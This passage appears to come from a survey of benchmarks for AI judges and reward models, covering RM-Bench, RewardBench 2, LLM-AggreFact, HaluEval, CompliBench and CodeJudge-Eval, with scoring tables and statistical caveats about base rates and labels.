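JudgeBench is designed to remove differences in style, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces them to measure how much they affect a judge.

Each of the 1,327 prompts starts with one right and one wrong answer. For the maths and code prompts, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and chose one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For the chat prompts, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors. For harmful requests in the safety set, GPT-4o's refusal is the right answer and a reply from an uncensored model is the wrong one. For safety prompts that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, the refusal is the wrong answer.

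GPT-4o's answers are usually long and formatted with Markdown headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite each one as plain text, then condense that into a short summary. This gives three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
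| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would average 50%, the same as a judge that guessed on every comparison. It is better to look at the easy and hard scores separately, because the average can't distinguish a judge that follows style from one that guesses.

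Correct and wrong answers can differ very little in content. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The top model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On the hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it usually chose a wrong solution over a right one when the wrong one was more elaborate.

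### Choosing the best of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge one right answer and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Suppose a judge prefers the right answer to each wrong one 90% of the time. It will pick the right answer out of four between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts. This may be one reason models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

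About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes contamination less likely. The labels come from a different process in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
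| Maths | 183 | It gets the wrong result | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It goes along with a request that it should decline | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly altered prompt | They relied on how they had produced the answers |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong on a question with several right answers | They checked by hand |

The factuality labels are the weakest, because they come from language models, which may share a judge's errors, and the researchers only spot-checked them.

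The Ties prompts have a separate score. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should rate all of them above any wrong answer without rating red much higher than green. The score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes.

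In an updated version of the results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork led with an average of 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Skywork's model did best on focus (98.4%) and worst on precise instructions (66.3%). Gemini scored much higher than Skywork's model on maths (89.8% compared with 77.6%).

### Scores in November 2026

These early scores are now mainly of historical interest. The most useful current comparison is by Subramanian, who ran 14 decision models and four generative judges on eleven benchmarks. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. All of them received the same rubric and returned only a verdict and a probability, so GPT-5.6 without reasoning could not work through a problem before answering.

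Subramanian took some of the decision models from a public leaderboard and the rest from a catalogue. Subramanian tried 30 catalogue entries on 100 JudgeBench requests each and kept those that handled the requests reliably and would cost at most $4 for the full set of tests. Some higher-ranked decision models were too large to run, so the best results here are probably not the best possible.

The tests used all of LLMBar and JudgeBench's GPT-4o set, and samples of the others. These are the results for the generative judges and four of the decision models:

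| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | – | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | – | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 75.7% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 86.8% | – |
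| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 88.3% | 87.0% | 86.4% | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 83.9% | – |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% | 76.7% | – |

For PPE, each generative judge scored 16 answers per question on a scale of 1 to 100, and the table shows how often its highest-scored answer was correct. The decision models were tested in a different format.

Five decision models, including d1-ultra, DReX-Max and Jev, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on the pairwise benchmarks and RewardBench 2.

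The JudgeBench figures are not directly comparable with the early ones, because Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders instead of marking inconsistent verdicts as wrong. GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed its verdict on 9.7% of pairs when the order was swapped, so under the original rule it would score between 74.7% and 84.4%. Opus changed its verdict on only 2.6% and would score at least 92.1%, still far above o3-mini's 80.9%.

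JudgeBench has little room left to separate the strongest judges. Opus missed about 19 of the 350 pairs and GPT-5.6 with reasoning missed about 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining misses may be due to mislabelled items. The set built from Claude's answers is harder. Four of the better decision models scored between 73.7% and 78.3% on it, compared with 81.1% to 84.6% on the GPT-4o set.

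Scores on LLMBar are also close to the ceiling, since experts agree with one another on 94% of its pairs. Subramanian's rubric may have lowered the judges' scores on LLMBar by a few points, because it told them to put correctness first and the user's instructions second. Tan and colleagues argue for the reverse order. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", they prefer the false reply "Barcelona" to the true reply "1+1=2", because "Barcelona" at least tries to answer. The wrong answer in an LLMBar pair may likewise contain no false statements.

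RM-Bench shows the clearest change since 2024. Subramanian ran four decision models on all 11,943 comparisons, including these two:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Jev 1.14 (2026) | 87.6% | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| d1-ultra (2026) | 92.4% | 89.4% | 82.1% |

Scores on easy comparisons have hardly changed, while scores on hard ones have risen by more than 30 points. The newer models still do worse when the wrong answer is more elaborate, but they now usually choose the right answer.

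### Solving a problem and marking it

A judge that can solve a problem can often mark it. If it works out that the capacity of the channel is 0.5 bits, it only has to choose the answer that says so. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions directly:

| Model | Right when answering | Right when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
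| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The two columns are close, and the models come in the same order in both. Four models is a small sample, but the newer results fit the same pattern. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by 17 points on PPE and 9 on JudgeBench, both of which require the judge to find the correct solution, but by only 2 on LLMBar. Reasoning helped the small model Qwen3.5-4B much more on LLMBar, raising its score from 67.3% to 84.7%, though GPT-5.6 had less room to improve. Subramanian also found that scores on two general leaderboards for decision models, neither of which includes judging tasks, had correlations of about 0.95 with average accuracy on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

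A correctness judge needs to be good at problem-solving. This is a good reply to the objection that these benchmarks mostly measure the same skill as ordinary maths and coding tests, so a developer might just pick the model with the best maths score. In best-of-N selection on maths problems, there is no answer key, so the judge has to work out which solution is right or go by appearances. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models at choosing the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

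A model's ability to solve problems can also differ from its ability to judge answers to them, which is a reason to test judging directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of JudgeBench's coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. All four models were better at solving the coding problems than at judging the pairs, by 14 to 38 points. In maths, GPT-4o was better at judging: it solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The coding set has only 42 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but a gap in the same direction for all four models is unlikely to be due to chance.

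The reply is less convincing for reward models used in training. Malik and colleagues trained a chat model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good chat models. Some of the highest scorers helped little, mainly because they were built on a different base model from the chat model. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models of 2024, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse chat models.

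## Classification benchmarks for fact-checking and dialogue hallucination

A developer who wants to catch false statements before users see them usually has only one answer to check, so the judge has to classify it instead of choosing between two. The most common version of this task is grounded fact-checking, in which the judge receives a claim and some evidence and determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The evidence might be a document that a chatbot retrieved, an article it summarised or a web page it cited.

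The judge is supposed to rely on the evidence alone, so a claim counts as supported if the evidence states it and unsupported if the evidence doesn't mention it, whether or not the claim is true.

### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 13,000 test claims, all labelled by people. Models wrote most of the claims while answering questions or summarising text, and nobody planted errors.

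| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact XSum | News summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences that cite a source | 358 | 69% |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
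| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |

(This LFQA is a different dataset from the set of expert preferences with the same name.)

The original datasets used different labels, and several had a category for partial support. Tang, Laban and Durrett reduced these to two labels. A claim is "supported" only if the evidence backs all of it, and any other claim is "unsupported". The "unsupported" label therefore doesn't show whether the evidence contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

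The last column of the table shows why they report balanced accuracy. A judge that called every claim supported would have a plain accuracy of 90% on AggreFact CNN and 23% on Reveal, but a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

### One unsupported detail

One item comes from an interview about airline delays. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labor problems. Another, Trippler, replies that he thinks those are in their control, then adds that he understands about the weather but that airlines should sort out their labor problems. A model wrote in its summary that some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree.

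The summary sentence contains four separate facts:

| Fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | Yes |
| Some airlines argue that labor problems are beyond their control | Yes |
| Experts disagree about weather | No |
| Experts disagree about labor problems | Yes |

Trippler accepts the airlines' excuse about the weather, so the third fact is unsupported and the whole sentence gets the label "unsupported". If the summary had said that experts disagree only about labor problems, the label would have been "supported". A judge could easily get this wrong by considering only Trippler's first remark.

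Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 check each fact in a claim separately and reject the claim if any fact failed. This raised its average score only from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. One possible reason for the small gain is that errors add up across facts. If a judge correctly accepts a supported fact 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a supported claim with four facts only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

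### Early results on LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Laban and Durrett also trained small fact-checking models. The best, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters and averaged 74.7%, about the same as GPT-4. Running it on the whole test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Later in 2024, Google's FLAMe, a family of judge models trained on human ratings, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the benchmark, though all of these models are now old.

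The average combines very different scores on individual datasets. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on Reveal but 59.2% on ExpertQA, where no model scored above 60%. When strong and weak judges all score close to chance, faulty labels may partly explain the low scores.

The average also gives every dataset the same weight, although some are small. AggreFact CNN has only about 56 unsupported claims, so a judge's balanced accuracy on it is uncertain by about six points either way. The gap on that dataset between GPT-4 (66.7%) and MiniCheck-FT5 (69.9%) is too small to show which is better.

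Some fact-checkers return a number instead of a label, so the researcher must choose a cut-off. Tang, Laban and Durrett used the midpoint of each model's range, because a new user may have no labelled data for choosing a better one. The choice of cut-off greatly affected some models' scores. SummaC-CV, an older fact-checker, scored 62.1% with the midpoint and 71.3% with a cut-off chosen separately for each dataset.

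### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinations

Real errors are expensive to find and label. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write them instead. They took 10,000 questions with answers, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 news articles with summaries from existing datasets. They then made a false version of each answer, reply or summary in three steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the correct text, the relevant knowledge and a description of the kind of error to make, with examples.
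2. It writes two false versions, one after reading all the instructions at once and the other after learning them in stages.
3. ChatGPT then picks the more plausible of the two.

The kinds of error depend on the task. A false answer to a question may contradict the knowledge, misread the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. For example, the correct answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 is "Conservative", and the false answer is "Labour Party". A false summary may contradict the article, invent something, or add a true detail that the article doesn't contain. In dialogue, ChatGPT replaced one name or thing with another, and in 83% of cases the replacement was similar to the original.

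In HaluEval, the judge is given either the correct or the false version of a response and must decide whether it contains a hallucination. For questions and dialogue, the standard prompt tells the judge to use its knowledge of the world and supplies no evidence, so the test partly measures memory. When Li, Cheng and colleagues added facts from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 76.8% on questions, but only from 72.4% to 73.8% on dialogue. Li, Miao and colleagues supplied the evidence in their 2026 study of the decision model Jev, and later had people recheck a sample of the disputed labels. A HaluEval score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports what the judge was given.

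ChatGPT also made different kinds of mistake in each part:

| Part of HaluEval | Accuracy | Hallucinations missed | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62.6% | 62% | 13% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 18% | 37% |
| Summaries | 58.5% | 77% | 6% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the published number of missed hallucinations, assuming half the items were false. ChatGPT accepted most false summaries but flagged more than a third of correct dialogue replies. Accuracy alone does not show that the judge was too lenient on summaries and too strict on dialogue.

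### Evidence in dialogue

One example that Li, Cheng and colleagues gave ChatGPT shows why dialogue is harder to label. A user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else he made apart from Batman films. The correct reply is that Christopher Nolan directed it, as well as *Insomnia* and *Inception*. The false reply names Steven Spielberg instead.

A judge given only the reply could not identify the film it was about. One solution is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, for example as "Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*". Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 do this for seven of their datasets, and it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims. The rewriting did not improve GPT-4's average score, perhaps because the evidence already made the subject clear. They still expect rewriting to matter when a system must search for evidence, since a search for "he also directed"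 would find little.

The knowledge supplied with the correct reply includes the fact that Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* but nothing about *Insomnia* or *Inception*. HaluEval counts the reply as free of hallucination because it is true, but it would be unsupported under LLM-AggreFact's rule, so the two benchmarks can give opposite labels to the same text.

People also say things in conversation that need no evidence. If a user mentions a favourite film and the chatbot replies "Great choice!", no document will support the reply, but it would be wrong to call it a hallucination. BEGIN, a 2022 benchmark of replies from dialogue systems, has a third label for such replies. Li, Cheng and colleagues describe its labels as fully attributable to the source, not fully attributable, and generic. A benchmark with only two labels has to leave generic replies out or put them in a category that doesn't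 fit.

Later dialogue benchmarks test more than yes-or-no classification. *HalluDial* (2024) has 146,856 samples and tests whether a judge can detect, locate and explain a hallucination.

| Benchmark | What the judge labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | A reply | Fully attributable, not fully attributable or generic |
| HaluEval, dialogue part | A reply | Hallucinated or not |
| TofuEval, in LLM-AggreFact | A sentence summarising a dialogue | Supported or unsupported |
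| HalluDial | A reply | Whether it is hallucinated, where and why |
| CompliBench | Every turn by a customer-service agent | Which rule applies, and whether the agent broke it |

### Policy violations in CompliBench

A customer-service agent can break its employer's rules without saying anything false, for example by offering a refund before checking the customer's identity. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges detect such violations. Its 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance agents average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

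The judge receives the full set of rules. Some apply throughout the conversation, such as showing empathy. Others are steps in a procedure or apply only under a certain condition, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human. To plant a violation, the researchers secretly change one of the simulated agent's rules. The agent follows the altered rule, so the researchers know which turn breaks the original.

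Yang, Yao and colleagues also made the violations hard to spot. They had one model confirm that the altered rule changed the agent's behaviour, and another check the new reply against the original rule. They kept the alteration only if the second model missed the violation.

This filter could also let in labelling mistakes. Suppose the original rule allows at most three options and the altered rule requires exactly two. An agent that offers two has changed its behaviour without breaking the original rule, so the second model would be right to find no violation. The researchers prohibit such alterations, but any made by mistake would easily pass the filter.

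These are GPT-5's results:

| Domain | Compliant turns correct | Violations caught | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
| Insurance | 91.9% | 83.9% | 30.0% |
| Airline | 91.7% | 81.1% | 47.3% |

GPT-4o caught only 51% to 57% of the violations. A verdict on a compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also names the rule that applies, so the first column doesn't give the false-alarm rate.

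The scores for whole conversations look poor mainly because a single mistake is enough to fail. If GPT-5's mistakes on healthcare had been spread evenly, it would have got only about 14% of the conversations completely right. It got 28%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of them.

Yang, Yao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 airline examples that outperformed the leading general models, even in domains it had not trained on. But the same process produced both the training examples and the test, so the model may have learned to recognise the kinds of violation that this process produces. It would need testing on real conversations.

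### Comparing answers against a source

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, present ContextualJudgeBench, which tests a similar skill through pairwise choice. The judge sees a source text and two answers or summaries based on it. There are 2,000 pairs, and the judge should apply four criteria in order:

1. Prefer an answer that declines when the source lacks the information, and one that responds when the source has it.
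2. If both responses are substantive, prefer the one that is more faithful to the source.
3. If both are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are also equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

The judge must choose correctly in both orders, so guessing scores 25%, as on JudgeBench. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. It is easy to read this as a poor score for fact-checking, but the results for each part are very different:

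| Part | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, question answerable | 96.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Refusal, question unanswerable | 48.4% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Faithfulness, answers | 84.4% | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 50.4% | 70.4% |
| Completeness, answers | 48.4% | 41.2% | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 60.6% | – |
| Conciseness, answers | 15.3% | 20.4% | – |
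| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 26.2% | – |

Conciseness lowered o1's average the most. When judging the conciseness of answers, o1 did worse than guessing, probably because it preferred longer answers. The correct answers averaged 116 tokens and the wrong ones 281. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised fact-checker, beat o1 on the faithfulness of summaries but usually preferred an invented answer to a justified refusal.

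A judge can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. Xu, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether each had used the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when they counted only correct choices based on the right criterion. Judges mostly used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often used the wrong one for completeness and conciseness.

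### Checking citations

Research assistants such as OpenAI's Deep Research write long reports with a source for each claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. All the pairs come from one long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes.

The judge makes two decisions about each pair, or 1,248 in all. It first decides whether the page is relevant to the claim, then whether the page supports it. For example, one claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

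The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date, swapping cause and effect or citing the wrong page. Six language models then judged every pair, and a person reviewed all their decisions. The models were unanimous on 870 decisions, and the reviewer settled the other 378.

Eight judges then took the test. These results are F1 scores for accepting good citations:

| Judge | Decision | All pairs | Disputed pairs |
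|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Relevance | 0.908 | 0.832 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Relevance | 0.700 | 0.420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Support | 0.750 | 0.672 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Support | 0.671 | 0.780 |

GPT-5.4-mini rose from sixth place on support to first when the researchers counted only the disputed pairs. This may be partly because it accepted citations more readily than the other judges, which would have helped if the reviewer found that many of the disputed citations were good. Only 115 decisions about support were disputed, and the judges' confidence intervals overlap even on all 624 pairs.

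Another reason for the shift is that GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the two judges that lead on the full set, were among the six models that helped to label the pairs. As labellers, they agreed by definition with the final label on all 870 unanimous decisions, which gives them an advantage on the full set. Leung and colleagues say that this overlap does not drive their findings on cost and quality. On the disputed pairs, GPT-5-mini still leads on relevance, but Opus no longer leads on support.

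Many of the disagreements about relevance come from the rubric's question of whether the page provides "supporting information". A judge could reasonably take this to mean that an on-topic page fails if it contradicts the claim. Clearer wording might resolve many of them without a better judge.

### Why planted errors can be easier to spot

Tang, Laban and Durrett left HaluEval out of LLM-AggreFact because they considered its errors unnatural. A model instructed to make an error tends to make a definite one, such as replacing Nolan with Spielberg. Errors that models make unprompted are often less clear-cut, and even people disagree about the unclear ones. In one of Tang, Laban and Durrett's training examples, the claim is that a couple married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the document says only that they lived there after the wedding.

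A judge may also be able to identify HaluEval's errors by their style, as in RewardBench's maths pairs, because ChatGPT wrote all the false versions and the correct ones came from older datasets. The filtering step doesn't prevent this, because it compares two texts that ChatGPT wrote.

ContextualJudgeBench allows a rough comparison between planted errors and errors that models made unprompted. A language model wrote many of the unfaithful answers in its question-answering part, while the unfaithful summaries contain unprompted errors that people later marked. o1 scored 84.4% on the answers and 59.2% on the summaries, and GPT-4o scored 68.0% and 50.8%. Planted errors may be easier to detect, but the source texts for the summaries were also about four times as long, which could explain much of the gap.

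The citation benchmark gave a similar result. Judges rejected at least 86% of the claims with even the subtlest planted errors. Their main weakness was rejecting citations that did support the claim. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, rejected 47% of these. A benchmark that counted only how many planted errors a judge caught would have missed this weakness.

Natural text is also difficult for current judges when they have no evidence. Li, Miao and colleagues tested judges on long passages of free text without a reference. Every language model they tried performed close to chance but was still confident.

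Planted errors are not always easier to catch than natural ones, since CompliBench keeps only those that a model has already missed. A better test would collect both planted and natural errors about the same source texts and compare how many of each a judge catches.

### Base rates and precision

A benchmark's base rate is the share of its claims that are false, and it is often much higher than in real use. For example, Li, Miao and colleagues used 1,500 HaluEval questions with both the correct and the false answer to each, so half of the answers were false.

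The base rate determines how far a user can trust the judge's warnings. If a share p of claims is false, and the judge flags a share r of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, then the share of its flags that are correct is

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

Take a judge that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones:

| Share of claims that are false | Share of flags that are correct |
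|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

Its balanced accuracy is 90% in every row. Nine out of ten flags are correct on a benchmark where half the claims are false, but fewer than one in ten are correct in a product where 1% of claims are false.

The citation benchmark gives a real example. Only 18.4% of its citations support their claims, far fewer than in most reports. The counts here are reconstructed from the rates that Leung and colleagues published:

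| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| Good citations rejected, out of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations accepted, out of 509 | 71 | 12 |
| Rejections that are correct on the benchmark | 95% | 90% |
| Rejections that would be correct if 90% of citations were good | 34% | 19% |

The two judges have almost the same F1 and kappa. On a report with mostly good citations, most of both judges' rejections would be wrong, and only about one in five of GPT-OSS-120B's would be correct. GPT-OSS-120B would still be the better choice if accepting a bad citation were much worse than having to check a good one.

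When errors are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a judge that caught 86% of planted faults in customer-service agents' work and raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs had faults, precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Lowering the interval's upper limit to 0.5% would require about 740 faultless runs without a false alarm, and precision would then be at least 90%.

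In a separate part of HaluEval, human labelers found hallucinations in 19.5% of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses. A judge that never flagged anything would be right 80.5% of the time, while Li, Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.4% for ChatGPT as a judge in their main comparison and 86.2% in another. The researchers chose prompts to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers, because they expected more hallucinations there, so 19.5% is not a typical error rate. A developer who wants to predict precision should therefore label a random sample of the system's own output.

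## Classification benchmarks for code failures and agent runs

Code is easier to label than prose because a researcher can run a program and see whether it works. Tests can't show whether a code summary or commit message is good, so people rate those. Papers on judging code cover three tasks: deciding whether a program is correct, naming how it fails, and finding where an agent's run went wrong. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

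### One faulty program, three verdicts

A problem in *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asks how many ways there are to climb n stairs, taking one or two at a time, if the order of the steps doesn't matter. For three stairs the answer is 2, because 1+2 and 2+1 count as the same way. Suppose that a coding agent submits this Python function:

```python
def ways(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 1
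    return ways(n - 1) + ways(n - 2)
```

The function counts 1+2 and 2+1 separately, so it returns 3 for three stairs. Suppose also that the agent worked as follows:

1. It read the problem.
2. It planned to count every ordering of the steps.
3. It wrote the function.
4. It tested the function on one and two stairs and got the right answers.
5. It reported that the function worked.

| Task | Right verdict |
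|---|---|
| Is the program correct? | No |
| How does it fail? | It gives wrong answers, and on larger inputs it runs too slowly or crashes |
| Where did the run go wrong? | At step 2 |

The label "wrong answer" describes what happens when the program runs. Another kind of label names the requirement the agent missed, in this case that order doesn't matter, and a judge needs the problem statement to find it. Someone could also reasonably locate the failure at step 4, because a test on three stairs would have exposed the mistake, so a benchmark needs a rule such as "name the earliest error".

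### What weak tests do to the labels

The function's label depends on which inputs the tests include. These are the labels it would get under a limit of two seconds per test:

| Numbers of stairs tested | New result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both answers are right | Correct |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Returns 3 instead of 2 | Wrong answer |
| 1, 2, 3 and 40 | Needs over 300 million function calls | Wrong answer and timeout |
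| 1, 2, 3, 40 and 100,000 | Exceeds Python's limit on nested calls | Wrong answer, timeout and crash |

A judge that spotted all of these problems would be wrong according to every set of tests except the last.

If the tests are correct, the only error weak tests can cause is passing a faulty program. If a bug affects a share f of inputs, k randomly chosen tests will all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. For a bug that affects 2% of inputs, 20 tests miss it 67% of the time and 80 tests miss it 20% of the time. Identifying how a program fails takes stronger tests than deciding whether it is correct, because the tests have to trigger every kind of error in the program, not just one.

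Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped problems with few tests. They started with 5,000 programming problems from APPS, an existing dataset, and required more than 20 tests for introductory problems, 80 for interview problems and 40 for competition problems. This left 457 problems.

### Failure categories in CodeJudge-Eval

Sixteen language models wrote a Python solution to each problem. Zhao and colleagues ran every test separately and gave each program one of nine labels. For each problem, they kept at most one program per label, which left 1,860 programs:

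| Label | Programs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 178 |
| Does not compile (a syntax error, in Python) | 172 |
| Wrong answer only | 456 |
| Crash only | 371 |
| Timeout only | 100 |
| Wrong answer and crash | 261 |
| Wrong answer and timeout | 205 |
| Crash and timeout | 44 |
| Wrong answer, crash and timeout | 73 |

There is also a version with six labels, and one with three: correct, does not compile, and any other error. In the three-label version, 81% of programs belong to the last group, so accuracy is a poor guide. Zhao and colleagues recommend macro F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label:

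macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₖ) / k.

It gives a label with 44 programs the same weight as one with 456. These are the results from 2024, with the first row calculated from the label counts:

| Judge | Accuracy, 3 labels | Macro F1, 3 labels | Accuracy, 9 labels | Macro F1, 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 81.2% | 0.30 | 24.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 0.38 | 30.8% | 0.14 |
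| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 0.51 | 30.9% | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown an example with reasoning | 77.9% | 0.45 | 35.2% | 0.28 |

In the first three rows, the judges had to answer with a single letter, so they could not trace through the code in writing. Seeing an example with written reasoning helped Claude name the exact combination of errors, but lowered both of its scores on the three-label version.

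GPT-4o's macro F1 of 0.38 is almost certainly too low. The published scores suggest that "no answer" counted as an extra label, with an F1 of 0, whenever a model left any program unanswered. For example, Mistral-Nemo called nearly every program correct in the six-label version, which would give it an F1 of about 0.177 on correct programs and 0 on the other five labels. Its published macro F1 is 0.0252, which is 0.177 divided by seven (the six labels plus "no answer"). GPT-4o left only about three programs unanswered in the three-label version, but the extra label would have cut its score by a quarter. Without it, GPT-4o would score 0.51, the same as Claude.

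Even an average F1 doesn't show which labels a judge handles poorly. Given their accuracies, both judges must have had an F1 of about 0.9 on the most common of the three labels, so their average on the other two, "correct" and "does not compile", was only about 0.3. A paper that reports failure categories should therefore give the F1 for each label or the full table of predicted and actual labels.

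A judge may also be able to guess some labels from a program's style, because GPT-4 wrote 100 of the 178 correct programs. About 54% of its programs in the benchmark are correct, compared with 5% of the other models' programs.

### Correct code that judges reject

Mistral-Nemo accepted nearly everything, but other judges are too strict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three judges programs that were known to be correct, along with descriptions of what the programs should do. These are the shares of correct programs that the judges accepted on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

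| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| A verdict, then an explanation | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix if needed | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| A list of requirements, a check of each, then a verdict | 72.0% | 67.7% | 82.9% |
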